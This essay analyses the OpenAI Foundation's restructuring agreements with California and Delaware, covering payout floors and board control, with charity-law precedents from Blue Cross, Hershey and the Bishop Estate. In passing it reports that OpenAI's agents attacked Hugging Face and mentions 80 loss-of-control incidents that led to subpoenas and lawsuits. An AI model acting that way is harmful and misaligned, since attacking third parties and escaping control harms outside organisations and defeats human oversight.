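OpenAI must also give notice before any material change to the safety committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period. No notice is required if the Foundation sells ordinary shares or changes its own mission. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The legally binding version is in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum includes a promise that this would "remain its mission as of the Recapitalization".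 The promise could apply from October 2025 onwards or only on the day of the restructuring. In either case, charity law limits any change to the mission, because money a charity receives for one purpose generally stays tied to that purpose.

Because there is no fixed fine, the Attorney General has little reason to pursue small breaches. If OpenAI never published its annual report on the mission, he would have to sue, and a judge would most likely just order OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI would risk contempt fines only if it disobeyed. The threat is more serious for large breaches, because the Attorney General kept all his other powers, including the power to ask a court to remove directors who betray the charity's purpose.

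The Attorney General's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If the information was inaccurate or incomplete, he could in theory challenge the restructuring itself. But courts are very reluctant to unwind a deal after investors have put billions of dollars into the new company.

The Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N stock, and with it the power to choose the company's directors and to veto a change to the company's mission. The memorandum's largest gap is that its list of events that require notice does not specifically mention this. The Foundation would probably have to give notice anyway, because giving up the stock would amount to a change of control.

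The Attorney General could then argue in court that the directors had given away a valuable charitable asset. He would have a good case if the Foundation received nothing for it, but a much weaker one if the company paid with, say, $40 billion of extra ordinary shares. The safety committee would keep its contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions, but the Foundation could no longer replace company directors who ignored the committee.

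The memorandum has no payout floor, concentration limit or cooling-off period, and it states that it contains all the terms, so OpenAI cannot have made a binding side promise to California about any of them. The closest term is a general promise that the Foundation will carry out its charitable purpose. A court could conceivably find that a charity with a stake worth nearly $200 billion breaks that promise by planning to spend 0.5% of it in a year. But few judges would want to set a percentage themselves, so they would probably defer to the board.

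Leaving out a minimum payout was odd, since requiring one would have cost OpenAI's investors very little. The attorneys general apparently used their leverage to keep the nonprofit in control and protect its role in safety, which OpenAI's original plan would have ended. They had far more bargaining power in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their agreement, than they have now.

### Delaware's statement and the investigations since

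Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on the day the restructuring closed. Its commitments are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two agreements. The few that appear only in the California agreement mostly concern the state itself, such as keeping the headquarters there. Delaware did not get a payout floor, a concentration limit or a cooling-off period either.

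Delaware's version of one commitment is slightly easier for OpenAI to meet than the memorandum's. The memorandum requires a second "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which casts some doubt on whether Paul Christiano, a newcomer, counts. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary omits the word "current", so his appointment clearly satisfies that version.

The two states did little in public to enforce the agreements until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware also served a subpoena, Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).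 Two weeks later, California sued both the Foundation and the company.

Other enforcers can act without relying on the restructuring agreements. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a state law on deceptive trade practices to demand records from OpenAI, and defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members. Florida had sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

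All of these actions concern the safety of AI products or tests. Neither California nor Delaware appears to have publicly challenged the Foundation's payouts, investments or board since the restructuring. California's lawsuit names the Foundation first among the defendants but does not rely on charity law.

California's choice to rely on consumer law rather than charity law was probably sensible. Under charity law, it would have had to show that the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, and it does not know what the safety committee was told. Under consumer law, it can sue the company directly and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people OpenAI had misled,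 the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The complaint also gives some evidence of how well the memorandum works. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. Under the memorandum, OpenAI was already supposed to keep the office informed through six meetings a year. If the accusation is fair, the state has not gotten what it needs from those meetings. OpenAI replied that it has worked constructively with the office and will continue to (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

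California is also asking for a court order to stop the risky testing. Such an order could bind the Foundation more tightly than the memorandum does, for example by requiring it to hire staff for the safety committee. A payout floor would not belong in a judgment about cybersecurity, but the two sides could agree to one in a wider settlement.

### How California treated its health insurers

In the 1990s California got much more separation between charities and the companies that grew out of them. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued at first that this was only a restructuring, so it did not have to give its wealth to charity. State regulators and consumer groups disagreed. When Blue Cross formally converted in 1996, two new foundations received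 cash and stock worth about $3 billion.

| | Blue Cross of California, 1996 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Foundations governed separately from the company | Foundation shares most of its directors with the company |
| Shares | Sold in stages, with most of the proceeds going to a second foundation | No duty to sell |
| Votes | Largely placed in a voting trust | Foundation chooses every company director |
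| Payout | 5% floor at the second foundation | No floor |

In a voting trust, a trustee casts the votes and the owner keeps the money. The national association that licenses the Blue Cross name did not want one shareholder to control WellPoint, so the California HealthCare Foundation gave up most of its power to choose who ran the company. In the earlier conversion of the insurer Health Net, the California Wellness Foundation similarly received shares that carried no votes until it sold them.

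The California HealthCare Foundation began as a social welfare organisation, a category outside the private foundation rules, so the ownership limit did not force it to sell its shares quickly. The second foundation, the California Endowment, is a private foundation and must meet the minimum payout.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that these conversions established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. She said OpenAI and its foundation are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles".

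The insurers are a good precedent for handling the money but a poor one for control. California had no special reason to want a charity to run a health insurer, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit exists partly to supervise the company. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, was closer to the insurer model, because the company would have run itself while a separate nonprofit worked on health care, education and science. The attorneys general insisted on keeping the nonprofit in control. They could still have required separate boards and a gradual sale of the ordinary shares, since neither would have affected the Class N stock.

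OpenAI received a similar recommendation from a temporary commission that it set up in 2025 to advise on its nonprofit. The commission's members included Robert Ross, who had helped lead the insurer conversion that created the California Endowment. The commission called for a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests, but its advice was not binding, and it disbanded after publishing its report.

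### Hershey and an enforcer that opposed diversification

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left his company to a trust for a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust had about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and more than half of the trust's assets were in the company's stock. That July, news broke that the trust's board wanted to diversify by selling the company. The board said the Pennsylvania attorney general's staff had encouraged it to hold less Hershey stock.

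People in the town of Hershey protested because they feared job losses. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale because it could harm the community, and won a temporary order in September. The trust's board then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, turning down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. The legislature soon made future sales harder by requiring such trusts to notify the attorney general and consider the effect on the community.

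The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share prices that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. Hershey's shares have since risen far above Wrigley's offer, as Fisher's defenders can point out, but the stock market has also risen a great deal, and the trust bore a risk it had wanted to avoid.

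Pennsylvania's attorney general did more for the school in 2016. After complaints about the board's spending and conflicts of interest, the office won an agreement that capped directors' pay, limited their terms to ten years and required several long-serving directors to leave. An attorney general can evidently be effective on board conduct, where the school and local voters have roughly the same interests, but unreliable on diversification, where their interests may differ.

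California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta secured. Selling the Foundation's ordinary shares would threaten the state much less than the Hershey sale threatened its town, because it would not hand the company to a new owner. Even so, a California official might hesitate to demand large share sales just before a stock market listing that could bring the state a great deal of tax revenue.

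### The tax authority and Hawaii's Bishop Estate

Hawaii's Bishop Estate shows what federal pressure can do when a charity has powerful allies in its own state. Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess, left a vast amount of land to fund schools for Hawaiian children. By the 1990s the estate was worth billions of dollars. The state's Supreme Court justices chose the estate's five trustees, who each earned close to $1 million in some years.

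In August 1997 five respected local figures published an essay, *Broken Trust*, that accused the trustees of mismanagement and self-enrichment. Margery Bronster, the state's attorney general, investigated and went to court to remove them. In April 1999 the state Senate refused to confirm her for another term.

Meanwhile, the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been auditing the estate. It threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption and collect years of back taxes unless the trustees left. In May 1999, little more than a week after the Senate's vote, state judges removed four trustees and accepted the fifth's resignation. One of the four lost her post in a separate case that two other trustees had brought.

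Like the OpenAI Foundation, the estate was a public charity, so the 1969 rules on payouts and self-dealing did not apply. The IRS got its way by threatening a penalty that would have fallen on the schools. The tactic worked because a court with the power to remove trustees was already hearing the state's case. Without such a court, trustees who cared more about their jobs than about the schools might have refused to leave.

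The same threat of revocation against the OpenAI Foundation would put tens of billions of dollars of charitable money at risk. Politicians can also abuse it. In 2025, during a dispute that had little to do with charity law, President Trump said Harvard would lose its tax exemption. A minimum payout with a known penalty is milder than revocation, but it gives officials much less room to choose their targets.

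### Extending the private foundation rules

Only Congress can really decide whether charities like OpenAI's should have to follow the private foundation rules, and no bill requiring this appears to have been introduced in 2026. But the idea has some support among other foundations. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a nonprofit of this size with no duty to distribute its resources "deserves everyone's attention".

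Congress has extended parts of the 1969 system before. In 2006 it applied the ownership limit to donor-advised funds. In 2017 it imposed a tax on the investment income of the richest private universities, much like the one private foundations pay, and in 2025 it raised the top rate to 8%. The university tax is a useful model because it applies only to public charities above a certain level of wealth.

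A law written with the OpenAI Foundation in mind could cover any charity that has more than $10 billion in assets, keeps over half of them in one company and controls that company. It could apply the payout floor and the ban on self-dealing but leave out the ownership limit, so the Foundation could keep its Class N stock.

One objection is that such a law would either target a single charity or catch others by accident. A definition like this might also cover the trust behind the Milton Hershey School. The school could probably meet much of a payout floor with its ordinary running costs, but the ban on self-dealing could disrupt its dealings with the chocolate company. The law could instead make every charity count investment growth when it calculates its public support, but that could turn many community foundations, which hold large endowments built from local gifts, into private foundations.

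Charities could also restructure to avoid a narrow law. For example, the Foundation might split its assets between two charities, each with less than half of its wealth in OpenAI. To prevent this, the law would have to treat related charities as one, as the ownership limit already does for some small holdings.

Under a ban on self-dealing, the Foundation could still use OpenAI's researchers and models, because private foundations may accept goods and services from insiders if they pay nothing and use them only for charity. The memorandum already requires the company to provide its help free. OpenAI could argue that the ban would cut off this help, but the ban would mainly affect purchases from the company and sales of shares back to it, which are the transactions that most need outside scrutiny.

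A more troubling objection is that the charity itself pays the penalty for a missed payout, so grantees would lose money because of the directors' decision. Congress could instead require the Foundation to pay the missing amount to other charities and fine the directors responsible. The fines would have to be far larger than the current limits for managers.

Stricter rules might also discourage founders from giving a charity control of an AI company. But Orson Aguilar, of the coalition that opposed the restructuring, argues that if OpenAI faces no real accountability, other founders will treat nonprofit status as "a temporary convenience" that attracts talent and trust until they can cash out. Both effects are plausible, though a 5% payout floor seems unlikely to deter founders who sincerely intend to give the money away.

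State legislatures could act without Congress, but Delaware has little reason to be stricter than other states because it earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. California could set conditions for charities that hold assets in the state, but a charity might move in response. The OpenAI Foundation would have to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters, which is at least enough time to go to court.

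The quickest route, which needs no legislature, is for the Foundation and California to add a payout floor to the memorandum by written agreement. If California were unwilling, the board could put a floor in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation and require the votes of ten of its 11 directors to change it. Under Delaware law, removing that requirement would also take ten votes. The nine directors who also run the company could not repeal the floor without persuading Christiano or Zico Kolter, although the protection would weaken if they could add more shared directors to the board.
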